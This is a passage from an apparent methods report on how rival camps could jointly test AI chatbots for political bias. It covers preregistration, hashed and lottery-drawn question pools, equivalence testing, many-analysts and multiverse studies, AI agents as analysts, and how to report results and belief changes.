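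To show how much freedom researchers have to search for a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. A researcher could have picked three models that showed anchoring and presented them as proof that the effect was general. The Washington Post's test and its re-run suggest that political tests also give researchers many ways to select the result they want.

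Another difficulty is that a model may not give the same answer twice. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. Their preregistered plan required the judge's rankings to agree at 0.99 when they sent identical requests the next day. The agreement was only 0.78, so they had to stop before testing their hypothesis. They concluded that using the same model name does not guarantee consistent measurements.

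When Zhu and Zhang later repeated requests, agreement was 0.805 within the same day and 0.800 across days, so a new version released overnight was not the cause. Companies process many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. Four providers had similar problems. Running a model on Zhu and Zhang's own server helped only while the server was not busy. Their task was an unusually hard case because the judge had to rank ten candidates that it rated almost equally. Verdicts on whether an essay is slanted may vary less, but the camps should measure this before relying on them.

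Finally, published questions can end up in a model's training data. The Post's 30 questions came from an earlier study, so a company could have trained on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that discussed them. Keeping the questions off the internet only partly solves this, because testing a company's model means sending the questions to the company.

### Declaring the pilot

The camps need a small pilot study to find out whether the software works and how much the answers vary. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their requests would have shown that their thresholds were unreachable. In a study of 8,000 answers, that would be 160.

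A pilot can turn into a search for the result someone wants. Under Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers disclose how many prompts and which models they tried beforehand, and they can register rules for changes in advance. For example, the camps could agree to rewrite the instructions if a model refuses more than 20% of the pilot questions, but not if they dislike its answers. The pilot should use questions that will not appear in the main study, and the paper should report the pilot results separately.

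*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes a check on whether developers registered a test's design before building the test. The camps could meet this standard by registering the claim, the measure and the smallest difference that matters before anyone writes a prompt. They would then register the exact prompts and settings after the pilot.

### Hiding the questions and drawing them by lot

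Publishing the questions in the plan would let a company train on them, but keeping them secret would let the arbiter swap them later. Publishing only a cryptographic hash of the questions, the kind of digital fingerprint that *Poli-Bias* used for its stored answers, solves this problem. *What Does a Harness Repair?* registered the plan for its fourth study on the OSF on November 3, 2026, kept it private at first, and later published the plan's hash so that readers could check the file.

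A lottery adds a second safeguard, because nobody can pick the most favorable questions if chance picks them. The camps could combine the two as follows, with numbers that are only illustrations:

1. Both camps approve a pool of 1,500 mirrored pairs of requests. The arbiter numbers them and adds a different string of random characters to each pair.
2. The arbiter computes a hash for every pair and publishes the 1,500 hashes with the plan. Without the random characters, a company could guess a likely question, compute its hash and see whether it was on the list.
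3. The plan names a public event that neither camp controls, such as a particular state lottery draw two weeks later, and includes a short program that turns the winning numbers into a selection of 700 pairs.
4. After the draw, the arbiter runs the program and sends only the selected pairs to the models.
5. After the run, the arbiter publishes those pairs with their random characters. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and repeat the selection. The other 800 pairs stay secret for a later model.

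A participant could still secretly try the whole pool on today's models and get a good idea of how they would score, even without knowing which pairs the lottery would pick. To prevent this, the camps can test a model that nobody outside its company can use yet.

### Testing the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Researchers would finish their plan on existing models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterward. Because that model was not available when they registered the plan, they could not have tuned the prompts to it.

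The researchers tried this on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models had to say which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer was presumably none. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days, and the second day should have been lower in calories about half the time. The researchers used 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some designed to mislead. Whenever a combination produced a false finding, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second.

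They then registered their own plan on March 25, 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out, and ran it on that model. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

Luck probably explains much of these numbers. On the diary task, a result counted as a false finding if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases, usually out of 100. A coin tossed 100 times will come up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable scores reached the threshold, so a score picked at random fell short 76% of the time. The scores that followed a false finding fell short almost as often, 73% of the time.

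The proposal is still useful, because someone who searches for a slanted result will often find one by chance, and a fresh test will usually expose it. But new questions put to the same model might also expose many of these chance results. The camps should use both safeguards. Waiting for a newer model without registering first would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false finding with at least one combination.

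The method also suits registered reports. Journal review can take months, and a model named in the plan might be out of date before the reviewers finished. Thomas and colleagues found that a researcher who registered on a random day would typically have waited about 10 days for the next suitable model from any of four companies. The plan can therefore contain a rule for choosing the model instead of a name:

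> We will test the first model that each named company makes the default in its chat app after the registration date. If a company does not introduce a new default within 60 days, we will test its current one and report this. We will exclude a model if more than half of its answers are unusable.

The 60-day limit stops a camp from waiting forever for a model it likes better. A company that knew about the study could still train its new model to be more even-handed. As long as the questions stayed secret, the company would have to improve how the model handles politics in general, which would benefit users.

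### Fixing and logging the version

During the run, the arbiter has to make sure every answer comes from the intended model. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers registered the exact version of each model. Their software compared it with the version name returned with every answer and stopped if the two differed. Chat apps may not show the exact version, so volunteers using their own accounts should record the time and whatever model name the app displays.

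For each answer, the arbiter should save the full prompt, any system prompt, the settings (including whether web search was on), the time and the complete reply. The arbiter should keep the same records for the LLM judge, since a change in the judge could look like a change in the model.

Zhu and Zhang's results also affect the check for hidden model changes suggested earlier, in which the arbiter repeats a few prompts at the beginning and end of the run. Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, so the arbiter should ask those prompts several times on the first day to learn how much the answers normally vary. The arbiter should also send the two requests in a mirrored pair one right after the other, in random order. If the company changes the model during the run, the change will then affect both political sides about equally.

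### Deciding how small a difference counts as none

A study can fail to find a bias because there isn't one or because it used too few questions. An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish these cases, so a skeptic could appear to clear a model by running a tiny study. Equivalence testing avoids this by having the camps first agree on the smallest difference that matters. The model then passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

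In the earlier example of the chatbot that writes persuasive articles, the smallest difference that mattered was 5 percentage points. Suppose the chatbot treats 336 of 400 pairs equally, helps only the Democratic side in 34 and helps only the Republican side in 30. The gap is 4 pairs out of 400, or 1 point. If each pair scores +1, 0 or −1, the standard deviation is 0.40, and the uncertainty is:

> standard error = 0.40 ÷ √400 = 0.02, or 2 points
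>
> 90% interval = 1 ± (1.645 × 2) = −2.3 to 4.3 points

The whole interval lies between −5 and +5, so the chatbot passes. The test uses a 90% interval rather than the more familiar 95% because it allows a 5% risk of error at each end. With only 100 pairs and the same gap, the standard error would double to 4 points and the interval would run from −5.6 to 7.6. The result would be inconclusive, because a gap of 6 or 7 points would still be possible.

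The same rule covers the other outcomes that the camps signed. These examples keep the standard deviation at 0.40:

| Pairs | Observed gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | Even-handed |
| 100 | 1 point | −5.6 to 7.6 | Too uncertain |
| 400 | 6 points | 2.7 to 9.3 | Too uncertain |
| 400 | 9 points | 5.7 to 12.3 | Republicans at a disadvantage |
| 4,000 | 3 points | 2.0 to 4.0 | Even-handed |

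Two of these verdicts could cause trouble if the camps had not discussed them beforehand. A gap of 6 points would be strong evidence that there is some unequal treatment, but not that it reaches the agreed size. With 4,000 pairs, a gap of 3 points is almost certainly real, and an accuser would be tempted to announce a "statistically significant bias", but under the agreement both camps would have to call it too small to matter. Bowes and colleagues had no such agreement in their study of political rigidity.

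Skeptics will usually want a wide limit and accusers a narrow one. Each side can test its choice by asking how large a gap it would tolerate in the other direction. An accuser who would accept a 4-point disadvantage for Democrats can hardly call the same disadvantage for Republicans a scandal. Narrower limits also require more pairs, about four times as many if the limit is halved.

Even 400 pairs are rather few for a 5-point limit. A chatbot that treated both sides exactly alike would have only about a 61% chance of passing, because the observed gap would often be too large by luck. About 550 pairs would raise that chance to 80%, and about 700 to 90%, which is why the lottery above selects 700. These figures assume a standard deviation of 0.40, so the camps should recalculate them after the pilot.

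### Why repeating questions adds little

Testers often ask each question several times and count all the answers. Suppose they ask 30 questions, as the Post did, five times each. That makes 150 answers, but a model that defends one side of a question the first time will probably do so again. Statisticians describe this with a within-question correlation, which is 1 if every repeat gives the same result and 0 if repeats are no more alike than answers to different questions. With a correlation of 0.6, the 150 answers are worth far fewer independent ones:

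> 150 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 44

If half of the answers were one-sided, a tester who treated all 150 as independent would report a margin of error of about 7 points either way at the 90% confidence level, when the correct margin is about 12. More repeats would hardly help, since asking each of the 30 questions 100 times would still give less precision than 50 independent answers.

A questionnaire can provide less information than its length suggests. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass Test and found that only 18 of its 62 statements affect the economic score, which runs from −10 to +10. The variance they report implies that a model answering at random would score at least 2 points left or right of center about a third of the time.

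This suggests changing the plan for 8,000 answers, in which the arbiter would put 200 questions to each model five times under each condition. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 answers from each model under each condition would give as much information as about 294 independent answers. Asking 500 questions twice each would cost the same to run and give as much information as 625 independent answers, and two answers to each question are enough to estimate the ordinary variation. The camps would need more time, because they would have to agree on 300 more questions.

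## Giving the same data to several teams

The camps' registered plan specifies one analysis, which they will have chosen by bargaining. Other researchers, with equally good reasons, might have analyzed the same answers differently and found a larger bias or none at all. A many-analysts study shows how much the result depends on the choice of analysis.

The organizers prepare one dataset and one question, then recruit teams, usually through an open call. Before releasing the data, they ask each team what result it expects. Each team chooses its own methods and works alone. In some studies, the teams then judge one another's methods without seeing the results. Finally, the organizers convert the results to a common unit where they can, and publish all of them.

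### Referees, brain scans and immigration

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams received records of 2,053 players in four European countries and their encounters with 3,147 referees. The organizers converted the results to odds ratios, where 1 means that players with the darkest and lightest skin have the same odds of a red card, and 1.5 means that the odds are 50% higher for players with the darkest skin.

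The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, nine did not, and none found a significant effect in the other direction. Most of the estimates were closer together than the full range, with 24 of the 29 between 1.02 and 1.48. The highest estimate was very imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66.

Teams that had expected to find discrimination did not clearly find more of it. The correlation between expectation and result was 0.14, though with only 29 teams the true figure could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49. The analysts' opinions came to match their results as the project went on, and by the end 78% agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown.

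Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) did something similar with brain scans in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. Seventy teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and answered nine yes-or-no questions about which brain regions were active, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. No two teams prepared the scans in the same way, as *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes. On one question 84% of the teams answered yes, on three others about 6% did, and on the remaining five between about a fifth and just over a third did. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critique of brain imaging, calls this "surprisingly little agreement". That understates the agreement on the three questions where about 6% said yes, because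 about 94% of the teams answered no.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to the dispute over AI bias. It gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Each team first reproduced part of an earlier study that had mostly found no effect, then submitted a plan and ran its own analyses. Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were negative and 17% were positive.

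Some teams submitted two conclusions, one for each way of measuring immigration. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. The teams could revise their analyses after seeing everyone else's results, but none volunteered to.

Breznau and his colleagues tried to explain the variation with 107 features of the analyses and the teams, but 95.2% of it remained unexplained. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that this figure mixes differences between teams with differences between one team's own analyses, which researchers report routinely. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the variation between teams at 11.2% of the total. They added that this was still enough to lead teams to opposite conclusions, and a paper's conclusion is what most people remember.

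### Whether the teams' politics affected their results

The organizers of the immigration study asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and reported that these views did not explain the results. George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and Nate Breznau, who had co-led the original study, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the views did explain the results (*Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, 2026).

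Their main criticism of that paper was that it compared teams while holding statistical choices constant. If politics affects results by influencing those choices, such a comparison hides the effect. Similarly, comparing only drivers who went at the same speed would not show whether impatient drivers arrive sooner.

Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by their members' views. Each result in the table is the change in support for social policies, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in immigration.

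| | Pro-immigration (31 teams) | Moderate (31 teams) | Anti-immigration (9 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | +0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | +0.027 | – | −0.057 |
| Average rating of methods by other researchers | −0.33 | +0.35 | +0.03 |

The adjustment accounts for team size and the researchers' disciplines, experience and statistical skill. It widens the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085, with a 95% margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.15. A gap of 0.085 is small in practical terms, but most results were so close to zero that it was enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of all the results to the 63rd. About 12% of anti-immigration teams' estimates were also negative and statistically significant, compared with 3% for pro-immigration teams.

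Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey's questions on different policies into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for people in the same country and year being alike
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

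The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the results of all the analyses that used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive. Replacing each team's actual results with these averages left a gap of 0.058, or 68% of the original. With another measure of the teams' politics, the share was 54%.

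The 68% is probably too high. If only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is that team's result, so the choices will seem to explain the result perfectly. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this must have happened fairly often.

The ratings in the last row of the table came from other participants, who read descriptions of the methods without knowing the results. These participants rated the moderate teams' methods higher than those of teams on either political side. Strong opinions may lead to worse research, or reviewers may favor familiar methods. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unusual method may be closer to the truth.

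### The replies to Borjas and Breznau

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected the pair's conclusion. They argued that the pair's coding of the disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that these estimates contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored the four teams, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they calculated and weighted the results as the original study had.

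The four teams dropped out because each was the only one in its disciplinary category, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams within the same category, and a team alone in its category has no other team to compare it with. The post also reports no clear link between politics and results before the adjustment for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl consider this pattern a warning sign unless the researchers can explain why disciplines would hide the link.

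In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) answered that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the comment required a correction. They also pointed out that their paper had already acknowledged its small sample. An article from their side in City Journal had called the average skew small and stressed the extremes instead.

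"Coding error" seems too strong for a decision about how finely to divide disciplines, but a finding that depends on four teams is fragile. The original study also looked at the correlation between teams' attitudes and their results without holding any of the teams' choices constant, and found nothing significant there either. So controlling for those choices cannot be the whole reason the two papers disagree. The data are compatible with a modest political effect or with none.

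Both sides had tried to settle the matter by running many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect in 88.2% of them, using a lenient threshold of P < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant effect in only three of them. Each pair had decided which versions were reasonable.

A reader of the blog post raised a more basic problem. Someone who favors immigration doesn't necessarily want the result to be more support for social policies. Many left-wing academics would welcome that result, but the reader's libertarian friends like immigration partly because it might reduce such support. A study of AI bias has a similar difficulty. Someone who thinks ChatGPT favors Democrats may be a Republican who resents this or a Democrat who worries about it, so the organizers should ask what result a team expects as well as how its members vote.

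### Objections to many-analysts studies

Teams may disagree because they are answering different questions. Engzell pointed out that the immigration study offered at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, so it tested several hypotheses under one name. Teams could also read the question about referees as asking either whether players with dark skin get more red cards or whether they get more for the same behavior. Only the second question calls for adjusting for things like a player's position. Breznau and Rinke agreed that more precise questions might reduce the spread, but said nobody yet knew by how much.

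Another objection is that a weak analysis counts as much as a strong one. In the referee study this made little difference. Teams with highly rated methods had a median odds ratio of 1.31, and the others had 1.28. Mistakes also add to the spread of results. In *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce an existing set of results, a task with a right answer. Teams with the original computer code got the same direction and significance 95.7% of the time, and teams with only a written description did so 89.3% of the time. Organizers should therefore check a team's code before they treat an odd result as a difference of opinion.

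The spread between teams' results also does not measure how far any of them is from the truth. Teams can get different results without any of them having made a mistake, and they can all agree and be wrong if they share a flawed dataset. Every team in the referee study relied on the same two people's ratings of skin tone. Teams studying AI bias would all depend on the same prompts, and if those prompts were loaded, even perfect agreement among the teams would not correct for it.

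### A many-analysts study of AI bias

The arbiter could give the teams the data after finishing the registered analysis but before announcing its result. The teams should receive the full text of the answers as well as the scores, so a team that distrusts the LLM judge can rescore them. Their question has to be narrow. For the chatbot that writes persuasive articles, it could be, "By how many percentage points does the share of full help differ between the Republican and Democratic requests in these pairs?"

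Each team should submit one main estimate in those units and list any others separately. The review *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* compared many-analysts studies but had to leave out the immigration study because it was unclear which of a team's many results to use. It also left out the brain-imaging study because the teams' main answers were only yes or no.

The organizers would recruit equal numbers of teams from the accusers, the skeptics and people with no public position, and record each team's numerical prediction before releasing the data. Borjas and Breznau had only nine anti-immigration teams, which was too few. Even 20 teams per camp would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the camps only if that difference were about 0.9 times the standard deviation among teams. The study could still show whether the conclusion holds up when people who dislike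 it analyze the data, which matters more to a federal buyer than whether partisans choose methods that favor their side.

The arbiter could make it harder for teams to steer their analyses toward a preferred result by first releasing only the scores, with the two political sides labeled A and B at random. Teams would then write and submit their code without knowing which direction helps their side. After that, the arbiter would reveal the labels and the text of the answers. Teams that want to score the answers themselves would have to read them, so they should submit their scoring rules before they see any.

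Next, each team would rate several other teams' methods from written descriptions, with the results and names removed. Each method should have at least two raters from each camp. The report would then give the range of all the estimates and the range of estimates from methods that both camps rated acceptable. If the second range is much narrower, weak methods probably caused much of the disagreement. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) offers organizers more general advice.

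Time is the main practical difficulty. The referee project took 20 months, and developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. Teams that receive clean data and a narrow question should be able to finish in six weeks, but good teams may not agree to that deadline.

### Running every combination

A multiverse analysis needs only one team, which lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results. This is quicker than recruiting 60 teams, and it shows which choices change the result, because the team can compare analyses that differ in only one choice.

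The weakness of a multiverse analysis is that somebody has to list the analytical choices it will vary. Breznau and colleagues built a multiverse of 2,304 analyses for the immigration question, and the listed choices explained about 16% of the variation in its results. The choices the researchers had identified explained less than 3% of the variation among the real teams' results, so the teams were doing many things that nobody had listed.

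A list of analyses can also be too long. LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) summarizes Auspurg's argument that including unjustified analyses overstates uncertainty and can hide a solid finding. She prefers "a few thoughtful models" to "billions of regressions". But someone has to decide which analyses are thoughtful, and she and Borjas decided very differently in the dispute over the immigration teams.

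For a study of AI bias, the two camps could write the list together before the data exist, just as they chose the test conditions.

### An example with 48 analyses

Suppose the claim is that a chatbot's answers are closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters, by more than the smallest difference that matters. The camps agree on these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
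| Weight of each topic | Equal; by how often users ask about it; by how important voters say it is |
| Refusals | Leave them out; count them as neutral |
| Reference public | People who voted in the last election; all adults who identify with a party |
| Scoring of answers | Average of human readers; LLM judge; left, right or neutral only; only scores on which readers from both parties agree |

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 analyses. The claim "holds" in an analysis if the whole 90% interval lies above the agreed limit.

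If the claim holds in 45 of the 48 analyses, no single choice can overturn it. Each scoring rule appears in 12 analyses, and every other option appears in more. Even if all three failures used the LLM judge, the claim would still hold in nine of the 12 analyses that used it. To avoid the conclusion, a skeptic would need a particular combination of choices and would have to explain why it is better than the 45 that support the claim. The camps should still examine the three failures, because a result on the opposite side of zero would be more worrying than one that narrowly missed the limit.

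If the claim holds in 20, it would be wrong to say that there is a 42% chance of bias. The 48 analyses use the same answers, so they are not separate pieces of evidence, and the total matters less than the pattern. Here are two ways to get 20:

| | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 20 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Pattern B | 10 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

In pattern A, the camps disagree almost only about refusals. They can jointly report that the chatbot leans toward Democrats when it answers but refuses so often that its average output stays within the limit. Refusals had a similar but smaller effect on Convovo's figures.

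In pattern B, the treatment of refusals does not affect the count. The camps should check the other three choices in the same way. If none of those choices separates the successes from the failures, the camps should look at the size of the estimates. If the limit is 5 points and all 48 estimates lie between 4 and 8, the analyses largely agree about the chatbot, and the count of 20 mostly reflects where the camps set the limit. If the estimates run from −10 to 20, the data cannot support either camp.

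The count is also easy to manipulate. Suppose that in pattern A the skeptics add a third treatment of refusals that is almost the same as counting them as neutral. This adds 24 analyses, probably none of which will support the claim. If so, the claim holds in 20 of 72, and the share drops from 42% to 28% although nobody has learned anything. So the camps should merge options that are nearly the same, and report results by option as well as in total.

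The same study can contain one robust claim and one that isn't, as the joint analysis of accuracy prompts did.

### AI agents as the analysts

AI agents can now do what the human teams did, at far lower cost. They read the documentation, choose the methods, write and run the code, and draft a report. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave each agent a hypothesis, a dataset, the quantity to estimate and at most an hour, and let it make the other choices in the analysis. The agents ran on two Claude and two Qwen models, all of which now have newer versions.

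Their results varied about as much as those in human many-analysts studies, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found much the same with 150 Claude Code agents, which tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. The agents did not settle on a single method, although they were copies of the same program. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that output differed between runs with the same instructions and settings. It recommends many runs, with models from at least two providers.

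Agents may vary in different ways from people even when the amount of spread is similar. They might disagree about choices that human experts agree on, and share habits that no human team has. In a study of AI bias, agents are therefore useful alongside human teams but are a poor replacement for them.

AI agents are also easy to steer. *ForkSCOPE* notes that the choice of model and the persona in the instructions shifted the agents' conclusions, even among analyses that an AI reviewer had judged sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned agents opposing beliefs and gave them the same data and question. Across political science, public health, psychology and biology, the agents often reached opposing conclusions, partly because they tried different kinds of analysis. An advocacy group or an AI company could therefore run a hundred analyses overnight, all using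 respectable methods, and publish the one it liked. A reader who sees a single AI-written analysis of political bias should ask how many others were run and what the instructions said.

The camps can turn this weakness into a test. Nobody can assign a human researcher's politics at random, which is one reason Borjas and Breznau could not prove that politics caused the differences they found. But the arbiter could randomly tell 50 agents that the chatbot is biased, 50 that it is not, and 50 nothing, and give all of them the same data. If even the agents told to expect no bias found a lean above the limit, skeptics would have little to object to. If each group found what it had been told to expect, the data would be too weak or the question too loosely defined to settle the dispute. Agents may exaggerate their assigned beliefs, so the test would show how far defensible methods can shift the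 result, and honest human partisans would probably shift it less.

Agents may also improve the list of choices for a multiverse. *ForkSCOPE* reports that in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, about a third of the 1,120 choices the researchers recovered from the agents' work did not fit their list of categories, and in one case an unlisted choice changed the conclusion. The camps could run agents on the pilot data, collect the agents' choices and decide which to add to the list.

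An accuser may not want AI to analyze data about AI bias. The agents should at least run on models from companies outside the study, and the arbiter should publish the agents' instructions and code. A statistician from either camp could then check any analysis by rerunning it, which isn't possible with an LLM judge's opinion that an essay is slanted.

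## Reporting the result and judging which protocols deserve belief

After the arbiter has run the registered analysis and the other teams have sent in theirs, the camps have to write a paper together. At least one camp will probably dislike the result. The camps will be tempted to choose wording so vague that everyone can sign it, which would tell readers very little.

### What the paper should contain

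It helps to give different parts of the paper different signatories. Both camps sign the account of what they found, which contains only statements that they both accept. For the chatbot that writes persuasive articles, tested on 700 pairs of requests, this account might begin:

> The chatbot gave full help with Republican articles 1 percentage point less often than with Democratic ones (90% interval: −1.5 to 3.5). We had agreed to call any difference under 5 points even-handed, so we call the chatbot even-handed on this task. We disagree about whether it is also even-handed with speeches and social media posts.

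Each camp then signs its own interpretation. The accusers might argue that the chatbot helps Republicans as often as Democrats but writes worse articles for Republicans. One participant told Isch and colleagues that their team had "left in the paper areas of open disagreement", and another said, "We should have measured this (but didn't)." Each camp's statement should likewise admit what the study failed to measure, so that the next team knows what to test.

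The arbiter writes a separate statement, as another participant recommended, because arbiters know things that readers cannot work out from the data. The arbiters who spoke to Isch and colleagues had seen which choices each team would have made without an opponent, and thought these choices could have produced confident, contradictory results. The arbiter should therefore list the main disputes about the design, what each camp wanted and how each dispute ended, including, for example, whether the skeptics had wanted to leave out every refusal.

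Most people will see only a headline, so the camps should also agree on one press release that quotes both. The angry letter about the Cogitate study of consciousness was partly a complaint about how the press had described the study.

A joint paper is likely to be less exciting than a paper by either camp alone. Isch and colleagues warn that reviewers may hold this against it, so they recommend combining adversarial collaborations with registered reports.

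### How far each camp should move

The paper should also report what each participant believed before and after the study. Isch and colleagues had to rely on people's own accounts of whether anyone had changed their mind, and they suggest surveying participants before and after future collaborations. In a dispute about crowds of faces, Mellers and colleagues showed that this is practical by comparing the two camps' confidence.

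Beliefs are easier to interpret if the camps agree beforehand how strongly each result would count as evidence. Suppose the claim is that the chatbot disadvantages Republicans by at least 5 points. With 700 pairs, a perfectly even-handed chatbot would pass about 90% of the time. A chatbot with a bias of exactly 5 points would pass about 5% of the time by luck, and the camps add 10 percentage points for the chance that their questions miss the bias. They agree that a pass is six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (90% versus 15%).

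Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. If the accusers were 90% sure of the claim and the skeptics thought it 20% likely, a pass should change their beliefs as follows:

| | Accusers | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before | 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 | 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 |
| Odds after a pass | 9 to 6 | 1 to 24 |
| Belief in the claim after | 60% | 4% |

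Both camps have learned something, but they still disagree. The accusers' confidence in the claim fell by 30 points, though they still think it more likely than not. A journalist who asked only whether anyone had changed sides would hear that nobody had, and would miss that drop.

The skeptics had a lot at stake too. Under the same assumptions, if the chatbot had failed, they would have moved from 20% to 68%, and the accusers from 90% to 99%.

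Readers can use these numbers to check whether a camp is keeping its word. If the accusers reported 85% after the pass, they would be treating a pass as only about 1.6 times as likely if their claim were false as if it were true, although they had signed a statement putting the ratio at six. They may have a good reason, such as a flaw that nobody noticed earlier, but they should have to name it. Past collaborators rarely conceded much, and reporting a number makes it harder to hide a small concession behind careful wording.

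A second pass of the same strength would take the accusers to 20%, where the skeptics began, and the skeptics to 0.7%. The gap between the camps would shrink from the original 70 points to 19. But the second test would have to use a different kind of request or scoring, because repeating the first test would also repeat its flaws.

### Whether people outside the study would believe it

American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) claims that adversarial collaborations can help repair trust in science. This is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether people believe the same finding more when it comes from a joint team than from an ordinary one. The existing evidence comes from studies of related questions.

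The most relevant experiments on politically mixed teams are about journalists. *In Diversity We Trust?* (DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, 2025) reports three experiments in which people read about a news outlet and saw a breakdown of its journalists' politics. *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that people trusted a balanced newsroom more than one dominated by either side, but no more than one whose politics they knew nothing about. Democrats and Republicans both distrusted newsrooms full of opponents, and neither gave extra trust to newsrooms full of allies. If the same is true of researchers, people would trust a mixed team more than a one-sided team, but no more than a team whose politics they didn't know.

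People may guess at academics' politics even when the academics don't state them. Altenmüller et al. (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, suggest that people rely on a stereotype of how scientists vote and trust those who seem politically similar to themselves. A Republican who reads about an unnamed university team may assume that it leans left.

Individual researchers lose credibility when they reveal strong political views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) presented 1,700 Americans with fictional profiles of scientists whose political posts differed, then repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people.

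| Scientist's posts | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist |
|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower |

They also asked 135 journalists, many of them liberal. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be due to chance. Journalists will decide how to present a study of AI bias to the public, and some of them may trust the accusers' representatives less from the start.

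The draft agreement asks participants to describe their political views, and these results suggest that doing so has a drawback. Hiding those views would be worse, since an opponent could reveal them after the results come out. The newsroom experiments suggest publishing the disclosures together, so that readers see a balanced team before any one member's politics. *Public perception of scientists*, a study of scientific advisers, reports that people generally preferred politically neutral advisers, but that Republicans and Democrats also liked advisers from their own party.

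### Findings that go against the researcher's own side

People seem to penalize researchers less for declaring their values when their conclusions go against those values. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) had 976 Americans read a slide from a fictional scientist's talk about BPA, a chemical in plastics. Some versions said the scientist put economic growth first, others said public health, and others gave no values. In the first experiment, the scientist said whether BPA was harmful. Declaring values didn't raise trust in any group of readers. It lowered trust in three of four groups when the conclusion suited the scientist's values, and in one of four when it didn't.

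Trust fell most among readers who put public health first. They trusted a scientist who favored growth less than one who declared no values, by 1.64 points on a seven-point scale when he called BPA harmless and by 0.67 when he called it harmful. In the second experiment, which used new volunteers, the scientist recommended a policy. Those who put public health first trusted a pro-growth scientist less, by 1.96 points when his recommendation suited his values and by 0.92 when it didn't. The volunteers were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, and some of the groups were small.

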